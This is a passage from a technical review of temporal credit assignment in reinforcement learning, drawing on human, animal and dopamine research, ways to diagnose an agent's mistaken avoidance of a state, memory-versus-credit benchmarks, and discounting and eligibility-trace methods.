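In a second experiment, the researchers varied only the instructions. They told participants in some blocks that each reward depended on the current choice, in others that it depended on the choice one or two trials back, and in others that the delay was unknown. The delay was actually random throughout. People credited the choice they had been told was responsible, and spread the credit over several recent choices when they did not know the delay. An algorithm with a built-in assumption about delay will likewise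 credit the step at that distance, whether or not that step caused the reward.

Brain imaging fits the macaque results. Among the 23 participants scanned, those whose lateral orbitofrontal cortex responded more strongly to rewards caused by their choices relied less on timing and frequency. In *Contrasting Roles for Orbitofrontal Cortex and Amygdala in Credit Assignment and Learning*, Chau, Sallet and colleagues (2015) found that activity in this region in intact macaques predicted whether the animal would repeat a choice after a win and change it after a loss.

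Longer sequences make the true cause harder to find. In *Credit Assignment*, Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez (2023) had people search an 11 × 11 grid for the most valuable of four targets, with at most 31 moves per attempt and 40 attempts, and compared their scores with those of several models. A model that gave every move equal credit came closest to people's scores, while models using TD learning did worse than people at first and better later. This does not prove that people credit all their moves equally, because a model could match their scores for other reasons. People also explored less than the models and brought their own strategies to the task.

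### Delay and causal judgement

Delay also weakens people's explicit beliefs about causes. Greville and Buehner (2012), in *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning*, asked 91 undergraduates to judge how well a button controlled a triangle on a screen. Each press lit the triangle with probability 0.5 or 0.75, after a delay of 0, 2 or 5 seconds. The triangle also lit up by itself once in every ten-second period, so participants could not be sure what had caused a flash. They spent two minutes on each of the six combinations and then rated the button from 0 to 100.

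Ratings fell as the delay grew. Delay had a slightly larger effect on ratings (effect size 0.37) than the real difference between the two probabilities (0.31). The better button also stood out less clearly with delays of 2 and 5 seconds than with no delay.

The same people chose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later, which measures how steeply they discount delayed rewards. If one mental process caused both effects of delay, steep discounters should also have been worse at recognising delayed causes. Greville and Buehner found no such link (correlation −0.11), and found none in a second experiment with 71 people. That experiment added a task in which participants worked out which of three buttons lit the triangle. Longer delays made them less accurate, and people whose ratings were less affected by delay were also more accurate on this task (correlation 0.36).

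Reinforcement learning makes a similar distinction between the discount factor and the settings that affect which earlier steps get the credit, such as the rate at which an eligibility trace fades. The learner in the two-room example does not discount at all, yet it still assigns the blame to the wrong room. The parallel is only an analogy, since researchers cannot use a correlation across undergraduates to set either the discount factor or the fading rate.

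### Why avoidance resists extinction

In a classic avoidance experiment, a dog hears a buzzer and then receives a shock unless it jumps over a barrier. Once the dog jumps every time, it gets no shocks, whether the shock device is on or off. *Extinction*, the fading of a learned response, may then hardly happen. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment by Solomon and others in which dogs kept jumping long after the experimenters had switched the device off for good.

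Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory, long the leading explanation, held that the dog first learns to fear the buzzer and then learns to jump because jumping brings relief. The theory does not explain the dogs' behavior well, because hearing the buzzer repeatedly without a shock should have worn away the fear, and with it the reason to jump.

Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed instead that the dog expects no shock if it jumps and a shock if it stays. Each jump confirms the first expectation but doesn't test the second. In reinforcement learning terms, the dog's value for jumping is correct and its value for staying is out of date. The dog is like the learner that never enters room A, so this finding does bear directly on algorithms. But the dog was right about the shocks while they lasted. It keeps jumping because it has no evidence that they have stopped, not because it misattributed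 them.

If this account is correct, blocking the jump should help, because the dog then learns that staying is safe. In experiments, such *response prevention* does reduce later avoidance, and therapists combine it with exposure to whatever a patient fears. Exposure alone can fail because of another credit assignment problem. Krypotos and colleagues give the example of someone who dreads a panic attack on a plane and flies only with anti-anxiety tablets in a pocket. The flight goes well, but the person can credit the tablets and still believe that flying without them is dangerous.

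Animals and people can also acquire avoidance in ways that a simple value learner cannot. Rats learn to run from danger far faster than they learn less natural responses, and people learn to avoid things by watching others or listening to warnings. In one experiment, participants learned to sort symbols into two arbitrary groups. After one symbol was paired with shocks, they also avoided other symbols in its group, which had never been paired with one.

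### What model fitting found in anxious people

Excessive avoidance is a central feature of anxiety disorders. Studies have found little consistent evidence that it occurs because anxious people learn too much from bad outcomes. These studies fit a reinforcement learning model to people's choices, with separate parameters for learning and for other influences.

Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser (2023), in *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, analysed the choices of 369 people and then of a second sample of 629. Participants chose 200 times between two options. One paid more often on average but sometimes played a scream mixed with a high-pitched sound, while the other never did. In the best model, people estimate the probabilities of reward and of noise, $\hat p_r$ and $\hat p_p$, with a separate learning rate for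 each. The value of an option is then

$$V = \beta_r\,\hat p_r - \beta_p\,\hat p_p,$$

where $\beta_r$ and $\beta_p$ are the person's sensitivities to reward and to noise.

People who felt more anxious during the task chose the noisy option less and so missed some reward. A lower ratio $\beta_r/\beta_p$, meaning that the noise weighed more heavily against the money, explained this avoidance. These people also learned about the noise slightly more slowly, but that did not account for it.

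These effects were small, with rank correlations of about 0.1 or less, and avoidance in the task was unrelated to clinical symptoms of anxiety. Participants also set the volume themselves, and when the researchers controlled for how unpleasant each person found the noise, the sensitivity ratio no longer explained the link between anxiety and avoidance. The learning rate for noise was also unreliable, correlating at −0.45 between sessions in 57 people who repeated the task, so the study cannot rule out a difference in learning.

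Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning*, compared 58 healthy people with 43 who had mood or anxiety disorders. Participants learned when to press a button and when to hold back, either to win points or to avoid losing them. In some blocks they were also at risk of an electric shock. The model gave pressing the weight

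$$W(s,\text{press}) = Q(s,\text{press}) + b + \pi V(s),$$

where $Q$ is the learned value of pressing, $b$ a general tendency to press and $V(s)$ the value of the situation. When a loss threatens, $V(s)$ is negative, and a large $\pi$ holds the person back. Someone can therefore have learned that pressing prevents the loss and still fail to press.

The groups differed only in this avoidance bias, which was larger in the patients, mainly under threat of shock. The evidence for a difference is modest, because the best-fitting version of the model treated everyone as one population, and the bias did not reliably correlate with self-reported anxiety.

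Other findings are mixed. *Understanding psychiatric disorder by capturing ecologically relevant features of learning and decision-making* (Scholl and Klein-Flügge, 2018) reports no consistent learning-rate deficit in depression, and describes evidence that anxious people adjust their learning rate less when the environment becomes more changeable. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2023) cites a study that linked worry to stronger learning from threat, and bodily symptoms of anxiety to weaker learning from threat. A meta-analysis that Yamamori and colleagues discuss found faster learning from punishment in people with symptoms of anxiety or depression.

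None of this shows that an artificial agent's avoidance has the same causes. But the models show that avoidance need not come from a wrong estimate. A learner may estimate a danger correctly but give it too much weight, or have a bias that overrides its estimate, and better credit assignment would not fix either problem.

### The dispute over dopamine

The hypothesis that the brain uses TD learning is based largely on the behavior of neurons that release bursts of a chemical called dopamine. These neurons respond to an unexpected reward. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, they respond to the cue instead, and their activity drops if the reward doesn't come. The TD error behaves the same way. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) also cites small dopamine signals that move back from the reward towards the cue during learning in some tasks, as TD learning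 predicts. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the hypothesis one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience but acknowledge some controversy about it.

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed an alternative. TD learning is prospective, since it estimates what will follow a cue. In their model, known as ANCCR, a reward prompts the animal to look back for what came before it. The animal stores the share of rewards that the cue preceded, $P(\text{cue} \leftarrow \text{reward})$, and uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a prediction:

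$$P(\text{cue} \rightarrow \text{reward}) = \frac{P(\text{cue} \leftarrow \text{reward})\,P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}.$$

The two associations can differ widely. If a tone precedes every reward but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, the forward association is 10% and the backward one is 100%.

Two 2026 papers from the same laboratory support the retrospective view. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a tone meant sugar water. The mice needed an average of 94 trials to learn this with 60 seconds between trials, but only 8.8 with 600 seconds, so the total training time was about the same. With the longer interval, the dopamine response to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many trials. The retrospective model explains this scaling. A TD model could reproduce it with a learning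 rate that grows with the interval, but standard TD theory gives no reason why it should. An artificial learner with a fixed step size will not show the effect.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to a memory when its cue stops predicting reward. Mice first learned that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar water half the time. They then heard tone A without any reward until they stopped responding to it. Mice that heard only tone A during this period relearned it within a few trials once its rewards returned, so the memory had survived. Mice that also received rewards after tone B relearned tone A as slowly as they had learned it the first time, and 40% never relearned it.

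The retrospective model predicts this, because only a reward that arrives without tone A can lower the share of rewards that tone A preceded. The main rival explanation is that mice treat the unrewarded trials as a separate context, which protects the old memory. To test this, the researchers gave one group only unrewarded A trials for five days and then only B trials. Under the rival explanation, the first five days should have protected the memory of tone A, but these mice also relearned it slowly. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons during the reward on B trials, the memory survived. The paper suggests similar methods for traumatic memories, but these experiments used rewards.

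Defenders of TD learning have an explanation for experiments that seem to challenge it, in which animals get extra rewards without the cue and then respond less to the cue. The cue still leads to reward as often as before, so its value need not fall, but the TD error at the cue can. That error is the jump from the value just before the cue, and the extra rewards can make the jump smaller by raising that earlier value. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) reports that the animals' responses in such experiments follow dopamine and not value. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) recorded from large numbers of neurons while stimulating dopamine pathways with light, and argue that the brain has a built-in circuit for TD learning.

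The dispute remains open, and other researchers accept parts of both positions or neither. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) presents evidence that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns and does not signal the error. In *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) propose a model that produces dopamine signals resembling prediction errors but learns its representation of time. Even *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025), which favours the retrospective model, acknowledges that other theories could account for its results.

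An artificial learner could use retrospective learning whether or not brains do, but this would not protect the learner in the two-room example. In the log, 25 of the 30 penalties came after a visit to A, so the backward association between A and the penalty is 83%. Penalties occurred in 30% of episodes and visits to A in 50%, so Bayes' rule gives a penalty rate after visits to A of $0.83 \times 0.3 / 0.5$, or 50%. This is the same rate that made A look bad before. The same calculation gives 10% for B, so the learner would still choose B.

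## Diagnosing whether delay, a hidden cause or missing visits is at fault

An agent may avoid a state because it learned a wrong value from late rewards, from data in which a hidden cause drove both behaviour and outcome, or from a few unlucky visits. It may also be right to avoid the state. Its scores can look much the same in all these cases, so an auditor has to change one thing at a time and see whether the error goes away.

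### The tests and the reasons for them

The first step is to count visits to the state, both in total and since the agent's behaviour or the environment last changed. If the recent count is zero, direct experience cannot correct the estimate, however good the learning rule is. In the two-room example, the log contains fifty visits to A, but the learner has made none in the fifty episodes since it took control.

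When an agent learns slowly, counting its successful episodes can help show whether exploration or credit assignment is at fault. Pignatelli and colleagues treat finding successes as exploration and learning from them as credit assignment. If the data hold enough successes and the agent still does not improve, they blame credit assignment, though nobody knows how many are enough. A practical check is to replay the successful episodes more often. If the agent then improves sharply, it had already found enough successes but was failing to learn from them.

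The next test is to force the agent into the state and compare the return with its estimate. The test overrides only the choice that leads there and then gives control back to the agent, because the estimate predicts the return under the agent's own policy. The two-room learner now inspects every time, so a forced visit to A yields a return of 0, while its estimate is −5.

One such visit proves little to an auditor who does not know how the rewards work. In the log, the average of −5 came from equal numbers of 0 and −10 returns, so a visit would return 0 half the time even if the estimate were right. Five zeros in a row would then have a probability of 1/32. Under the unconfounded average of −3, 70% of visits return 0, so ruling it out takes about nine zeros in a row.

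Forced visits also show whether the agent is right to avoid A, but the auditor must compare A's average return with B's return of −1, not with the agent's estimate of −5 for A. If forced visits to A averaged −3, the estimate would be wrong, but the agent would still be right to avoid A. If a bad visit could do lasting harm, the auditor should run the test in a simulator.

One test is to move the reward to the step that caused it and retrain a fresh copy of the learner on the same data. If the error disappears, it depended on the delay. Deducting the 10 points at the moment of skipping gives the averages already shown, 0 for A and −1 for B. However, moving the reward can also hide a confounder, because lateness still sends the controller into A but no longer affects the return from there. The test would change nothing in the clinic with two treatments, where the outcome is immediate.

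The auditor should therefore also leave the delay in place and add either recent history or the suspected confounder to the state. Comparing episodes with the same value of the confounder removes its influence. With the inspection record added, A is ahead by 1 whether or not the controller inspected. Adding lateness would also work if nothing else links the room to the inspection. Adding only facts settled before the choice is safest, because adding a variable that the choice affects can hide a real effect or create a false one. Each addition also leaves fewer episodes in each comparison. For example, only five of the hundred episodes went through B without an inspection.

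Randomising the action doesn't require guessing what the hidden cause is. If a coin flip decides the room, lateness can't affect the choice, so any systematic difference between the rooms is an effect of the room. This test needs much more data. With a penalty in 30% of episodes, it takes about 170 visits to each room before a difference of 1 is twice its standard error.

### Matching results to causes

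In this table, "stays" and "goes" refer to the error in the agent's estimates.

| Recent visits | Forced visits | Reward paid at once | History or confounder added | Action randomised | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Better than the estimate and the alternative | Stays | Stays | Goes, because visits resume | Missing visits |
| Many | Estimate moves towards the returns slowly or not at all | Goes | Stays | Stays | Delay |
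| Many, but chosen by another policy | Average differs from the one in the log | Stays or goes | Goes if the variable is the right one | Goes | Hidden cause |
| Many | Estimate averages over situations that differ | Often goes | Goes | Stays | Poor memory |
| Any number | Returns scatter around the estimate | Stays | Stays | Shrinks only with more data | Noise |
| Few or none | Reliably worse than the alternative | Ranking unchanged | Ranking unchanged | Ranking unchanged | None: the avoidance is justified |

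If the agent avoids a state that its estimate ranks highest, something other than the estimate is at fault, such as a bias that overrides it, like the one in the patients Mkrtchian and colleagues studied.

The two-room example matches more than one row of the table. The learner keeps avoiding A because of missing visits, since it has not visited A recently and forced visits return 0. Prompt payment, the inspection record and the coin toss each put A back ahead of B, so the original error came from a hidden cause acting through a delay. Comparing the log, the coin toss and the forced visits also splits A's error as before, into 2 points from confounding and 3 from the change in inspection habits.

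### Memory and credit assignment

Failures of memory are easy to mistake for failures of credit assignment. A late reward depends on the past, so an agent has to remember that past to predict the reward. Delivering the reward immediately removes both the memory problem and the credit assignment problem.

Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, defined a separate length for each. Write $h$ for the whole history up to step $t$, and $h^{(n)}$ for its last $n$ observations with the actions between them. The *memory length* of the reward is the smallest $n$ for which the shortened history predicts the reward as well as the whole one does:

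$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h^{(n)}, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h, a_t].$$

A second length measures how much history is needed to predict the next observation. Ni and colleagues prove that some optimal policy never has to look further back than the larger of the two lengths.

*Credit assignment length* looks forward. Let $G_n^\pi(h,a)$ be the expected discounted sum of the next $n$ rewards if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then follows policy $\pi$. The length is the smallest $n$ at which a best action $a^*$ pulls ahead of every action $a'$ that is not among the best:

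$$c(h;\pi) = \min\{\,n : G_n^\pi(h,a^*) > G_n^\pi(h,a') \ \text{for all such } a'\,\}.$$

The value for a whole policy is the largest value over the histories that occur under it, and the value for a task is the smallest value over its optimal policies.

If inspecting, entering a room and leaving it count as three steps, the decision to inspect has a credit assignment length of 3 and the choice of room has a length of 2. Predicting the reward requires a memory of three steps. Choosing well requires no memory of the inspection, because room A is better with or without one. These numbers are the same whether the rooms in the log were chosen based on lateness or by a coin flip, so they can't be used to detect confounding. The credit assignment length also ignores noise in the rewards along the way, which is known to make learning harder.

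To test memory and credit assignment separately, Ni and colleagues built two mazes. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent sees a clue at the start of a corridor, walks to the far end and turns towards one of two goals. It loses a little reward whenever it falls behind schedule, so a wrong step lowers its reward immediately. The memory length is the whole episode, and the credit assignment length is 1. In the Active T-Maze, the clue is one step behind the starting point. Stepping back to read it increases the agent's reward only at the end, so both lengths equal the whole episode.

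Ni and colleagues trained the same algorithm with two kinds of neural network: an LSTM, which compresses the past into a running summary, and a Transformer, which can access each earlier step directly. In the passive maze, the Transformer succeeded at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps, while the LSTM began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250, although the Transformer did better at lengths of around 100. The Transformer's success in the passive maze showed that it could remember the clue, and its returns in the active maze showed that it was reaching the junction, so they concluded that credit assignment was the bottleneck.

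A second pair of tasks, with images as input, is weaker evidence for this. In Key-to-Door, an agent must pick up a key, spend a long middle phase collecting apples for small rewards and then open a door. Both networks had low success rates at a length of 250. In the matching memory task, Passive Visual Match, the Transformer's success rate at long lengths was close to one in three, the rate expected from guessing, so its failure in Key-to-Door could have been a failure of memory.

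Later work suggests that memory was partly at fault. Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Hadamard Memory*, kept the learning algorithm fixed and changed only the memory module. Their module learns what to erase and what to strengthen at each step. It reached a high success rate in Key-to-Door with middle phases of 250 and 500 steps, where the other modules learned nothing useful. They ran each condition only three times, but a new memory module should not have helped if memory had nothing to do with the failure.

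The two abilities are also hard to separate during training, because the agent has to learn what is worth remembering. *Memo* (2025) points out that attention, the Transformer's way of looking back, carries the learning signal directly from a late step to an early memory, while a recurrent network has to pass it back through every step in between. Other recent results also suggest that the original finding is specific to the small GPT-2 networks behind it. In *RLBenchNet* (2025), Transformer-XL and variants of the newer Mamba architecture did well in DoorKey, a small grid with a key and a locked door, while LSTMs struggled. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) used the same two T-mazes, where agents that learn to manage their own memory quickly matched agents that had the right history length from the start.

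Ni and colleagues' figure of 1,500 steps applies to a Transformer whose context window, the stretch of past it can look at, is as long as the episode. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar agent with a window of 14 steps. The agent often succeeded when the clue lay anywhere from 7 to 22 steps back, but failed when the clue always lay 22 steps back. The paper recommends fixing the distance to the clue and choosing the window relative to it. This procedure cannot distinguish memory from credit assignment, because the paper treats the two as a single ability.

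### What the standard tasks fail to isolate

Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, assembled small experiments that each target one ability and become harder by degrees. A developer can use them as unit tests and learn, for example, that an agent's credit assignment breaks down beyond 20 steps. Ni and colleagues estimated what several of these and other common tasks demand:

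| Task | Longest episode tried | Memory needed to act well | Memory needed to predict rewards and observations | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Length (behaviour suite) | 100 | Whole episode | Whole episode | 1 |
| Umbrella Length (behaviour suite) | 100 | 1 | 1 | Whole episode |
| Key-to-Door | 530 | Short | Whole episode | Whole episode |
| Delayed Catch | 280 | 1 | Whole episode | Whole episode |
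| Episodic MuJoCo | 1,000 | 1 | Whole episode | Whole episode |

Umbrella Length comes closest to a pure test of credit assignment. Only the first decision affects the final reward, and the random rewards that arrive in between do not depend on the agent's actions. These random rewards therefore act as noise, although Osband and colleagues call the intervening variables "confounding".

In Memory Length, the agent's actions do not change what it sees, so ordinary supervised learning could solve the task. A recurrent agent did well up to 30 steps and no better than chance beyond that, because its training passed errors back only 30 steps. Someone who saw only the score might have blamed the network's capacity.

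Deep Sea, also from the suite, tests for missing visits. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if it moves right at each of $N$ steps, and every move right carries a small penalty. An agent moving at random succeeds on average once in $2^N$ episodes, or about once in a million for $N = 20$. The task isolates exploration, but it doesn't test whether an agent can recover after it has wrongly blamed an action. Deferred Effects, one of the tasks that Pignatelli and colleagues list, comes closer to testing this. The agent receives an immediate penalty for switching on a light, which then lets it find valuable cakes in a dark room. An agent that avoids the switch might be failing because of the delay, a lack of exploration or both.

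Key-to-Door tests memory and exploration as well as credit assignment, since the agent must first find the key by chance. The apples also distort the return. In Passive Visual Match, which has the same apple phase, the Transformer earned much higher returns than the LSTM by collecting more apples, although it found the right door only slightly more often. The rate of door openings is therefore more informative than the return. *Look Back* (2026) still uses a version of the task, in which the agent moves along a line past random distractor rewards.

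Experimenters can also take a familiar benchmark, withhold its rewards and give the agent their sum at the end of the episode. Episodic MuJoCo does this with simulated robots, and Delayed Catch does it with a game of catching a ball. The delay adds a memory problem, because the agent can act well on what it currently sees but must remember the whole episode to predict the final sum. These tasks are easier than many real ones in one respect, because the total is a sum of separate contributions and no action matters only in combination with another.

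In all of these tasks the agent normally learns from actions it chose itself, so no hidden cause influences both its choices and the outcome. Someone who suspects confounding has to build a test for it, such as by training the agent on a log like the one from the two rooms.

### What can serve as the true credit

Testing credit directly requires a reference value to compare it with. Sometimes the tester knows the causes, as in the two rooms. In Delayed Catch, the catches produce the final reward, so the tester can check whether those steps get the credit.

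In a small task, the tester can calculate the values exactly. A policy determines a matrix $P$ of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and a vector $r$ of expected rewards. The values then satisfy $v = r + \gamma P v$, so

$$v = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a corridor of ten cells with a key at one end and a door at the other, which is small enough to compute $P$ for any policy.

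For larger tasks, the tester can reset a simulator to the same state many times, try each action and let the policy continue. This can take far less data than randomising across separate episodes. If the simulator is reset to the moment just after the inspection decision, A beats B by exactly 1 in every pair of runs, whereas the coin toss needed about 170 visits to each room.

Even a perfect reference depends on what the action is compared with. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) measured the credit for each of the 13 steps in a solution to DoorKey. The steps after the door earned credit when compared with an agent that moves at random, but almost none when compared with one that already knew how to walk to the goal from there. In the two-room example, entering A is worth 1 compared with always entering B, but 0.5 compared with choosing by coin toss. *From Reasoning to Agentic*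 (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, accordingly calls for reproducible comparisons with a stated reference and an uncertainty interval, rather than a "ground-truth credit" label free of assumptions.

A higher score is weaker evidence of better credit assignment. Pignatelli and colleagues note that it can also come from better exploration, optimisation or representations, or from luck. They accept it as evidence when two algorithms differ only in how they assign credit and the gain is statistically significant.

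A low average error in the value estimates can also mislead. An agent that never reaches a reward may predict zero everywhere and be right about every state it visits. The two-room learner's estimate is nearly exact for B, which it visits, but off by 5 for A. A tester who measures errors only in the states the agent visits will miss the error for A. Testing on a fixed set of states that includes A would catch it, as long as the reference values are for the agent's current policy. A was worth −3 under the old inspection habits, so a tester using that value would measure an error of 2 instead of 5.

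## Choosing how far back credit reaches

When the tests suggest that delay is the problem, the first settings to adjust are ones most learners already have. The discount factor sets how much a late reward counts. The length of a multi-step return, or the decay of an eligibility trace, controls how far back each new error travels. If that distance is too short, learning is usually just slow, but if the discount factor is too low, the learner can reject a good action forever.

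### The discount factor

A reward that arrives $k$ steps after an action counts for $\gamma^k$ of its size. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37%.

Many tasks give no reason to value late rewards less. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, assume that every reward really counts in full and use discounting only to reduce noise. They describe an action's effects with a response function,

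$$\chi(l; s, a) = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t = s, a_t = a] - \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t = s],$$

which is the difference the action makes to the reward $l$ steps later, compared with the policy's usual behaviour. The discounted advantage is the sum of $\gamma^l \chi(l; s, a)$ over all $l$. Discounting therefore almost erases effects that arrive much later than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. It also removes the noise in those late rewards. More data won't bring the lost effects back, because the learner is estimating a different quantity.

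In the game Invest, where Bontrager and colleagues' agents came to avoid the bankers, the discount factor can determine whether investing looks worthwhile. For an agent that acts once per tick with $\gamma = 0.99$, the blue banker's payment of 10 after 90 ticks is worth $10 \times 0.99^{90} \approx 4.0$. The banker takes 5, so investing looks like a loss even if the agent knows exactly where the money came from. Investing is worthwhile only if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.992 for the blue banker, 0.987 for the red one and 0.983 for the green one. The agents abandoned the bankers in the same order, blue, then red, then green, but this is also the order of the delays, so it does not show that discounting was the cause.

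### Multi-step returns and eligibility traces

Suppose every episode passes through the same five states in order and ends with a reward of 1, with $\gamma = 1$, a step size of 0.1 and all estimates starting at zero. In the first episode, one-step TD learning changes only the last state's estimate, to 0.1. In the second episode, the fourth state's estimate rises to $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. The first state's estimate stays at zero until the fifth episode, when it rises to $0.1^5 = 0.00001$. The first state's estimate takes 47 episodes to get halfway to its true value of 1, while the last state's takes 7.

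A multi-step return speeds this up by using $n$ actual rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}).$$

The $n$-step update is $V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha[G_t^{(n)} - V(s_t)]$. With $n = 5$, the estimated value of the opening state changes by 0.1 in the first episode, but a reward that arrives one step beyond the window has no direct effect.

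The method TD(λ) avoids this sharp cut-off by averaging the returns of all lengths, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ per step:

$$G_t^\lambda = (1-\lambda)\big[\,G_t^{(1)} + \lambda\, G_t^{(2)} + \lambda^2 G_t^{(3)} + \dots\big] = V(s_t) + \sum_{i \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^i \delta_{t+i},$$

where $\delta_t$ is the TD error at step $t$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives one-step TD, and $\lambda = 1$ gives Monte Carlo learning.

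The learner doesn't have to wait for the future errors in this sum. It can keep an eligibility trace $e(s)$ for every state and carry out three updates at each step:

$$e(s) \leftarrow \gamma\lambda\, e(s) \ \text{for all } s, \qquad e(s_t) \leftarrow e(s_t) + 1, \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e(s) \ \text{for all } s.$$

All traces decay, the current state's trace rises by 1, and the learner then updates every state's value by the new error in proportion to that state's trace. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the value of the chain's first state changes by $0.1 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.066$ in the first episode. This version is an *accumulating* trace, so a state visited ten times gets credit for each visit. A *replacing* trace is capped instead, which helps when an agent keeps returning to the same states before it reaches a reward.

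The weight of an error on a state $k$ steps back is $(\gamma\lambda)^k$, which can be much smaller than discounting alone would suggest:

| $\gamma$ | $\lambda$ | Weight 10 steps back | Weight 100 steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 82% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 54% | 0.2% |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 90% | 33% |

Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 while leaving $\lambda$ at 0.95 hardly changes how much credit travels back 100 steps within an episode. The remaining credit has to travel through the value estimates over many episodes.

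### Generalised advantage estimation

Many learners adjust a policy directly, making actions with a positive advantage more likely. Schulman and colleagues adapted the same weighting for this purpose. Their generalised advantage estimator, which later came into use for language models as well, is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage estimate is the TD error. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the discounted return minus the estimated value of the state. The estimate then varies more but gives the right average for the chosen $\gamma$ even if the value estimates are wrong.

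A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 biases the policy update no matter how accurate the value estimates are, whereas a $\lambda$ below 1 biases it only when they are inaccurate. Schulman and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$, and they think this difference is the likely reason. They used the estimator to teach simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to run, and a two-legged one to stand up from the floor.

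### Bias and variance under long delays

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) gives two results on how delay harms each method. The next section covers the paper's remedy, redistributing the reward.

The paper first concludes that the number of updates needed to correct bias in TD learning grows exponentially with the delay. If all estimates start at zero and the only reward comes at the end, the first update to a state $i$ steps before the last state is at most $\alpha^{i+1}$ of the reward, as in the five-state chain. With an eligibility trace, the error decays as $(\gamma\lambda)^k$ over $k$ steps.

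The proof does not fully support that conclusion, because it covers only the size of the first update, and later updates are larger. In a chain of ten states, the first state gets halfway to its true value after 97 episodes, only about twice as many as in a chain of five. The paper makes its claim for agents that take varying paths, but its own experiment does not show exponential growth either. In one task, the first action determined the expected final reward and random events added noise. Q-learning with traces, a TD method that learns action values, needed about 66,000 episodes at a delay of 10 steps, 172,000 at 20 and 467,000 at 40. The first doubling of the delay multiplied the number of episodes by 2.6. If growth were exponential, the second would have multiplied it by 6.7, but it did so by only 2.7. Monte Carlo learning still needed far fewer episodes, at 11,000, 23,000 and 57,000.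 The comparison somewhat understates how well traces can perform, since this version resets them to zero after every exploratory action.

The second result concerns variance in Monte Carlo learning. Write $\sigma^2(s,a)$ for the variance of the return after action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies

$$\sigma^2(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}[r \mid s,a] + \gamma^2\big(\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(s',a')] + \mathrm{Var}[q^\pi(s',a')]\big),$$

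where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. Randomness at a late step therefore adds to the variance of every earlier state and action that can lead there. If each state has two possible predecessors and their paths rarely overlap, randomness ten steps later affects more than a thousand estimates. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that this number grows exponentially with the delay at first, then only linearly once the randomness affects nearly all the states at each earlier step. It is the number of noisy estimates that grows so fast, and not necessarily the noise in each one.

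The usual account is that TD learning adds some bias to reduce variance. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction Using Control Variates*, explain where the lower variance comes from. In each phase of their setting, the learner draws $n$ fresh stretches of $k$ steps from every state, then updates all its estimates at once. They prove that after many phases, for any $k$, a TD estimate has no higher variance than a Monte Carlo average over $n$ complete returns.

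TD benefits when the stretches end in different states, because the estimates of those states come from different earlier episodes. The learner in effect averages over many more episodes than it drew in the current phase. If all $n$ stretches end in the same state, they share one estimate, and averaging them doesn't reduce its error.

Pan and Schölkopf tested this on a loop of eight states in which random actions earned small gains or losses. When every action moved the agent forward one state, TD had the same error as Monte Carlo learning in the end, whether $k$ was 4, 16 or 64. When the agent instead stayed where it was a quarter of the time, its stretches ended in different states, and the extra randomness made the TD estimates more accurate. So on a single fixed path like the five-state chain, one-step TD is slow and has no long-run variance advantage to make up for it.

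The theorem's comparison favors TD because TD has seen many phases of data by the time its estimate settles. A second result is that, for equal amounts of data, several short updates in a row have no more variance than one long update. Both results apply to tables of values learned from independently drawn samples. Pan and Schölkopf leave open how far the results extend to an agent that learns from consecutive steps of its own experience.

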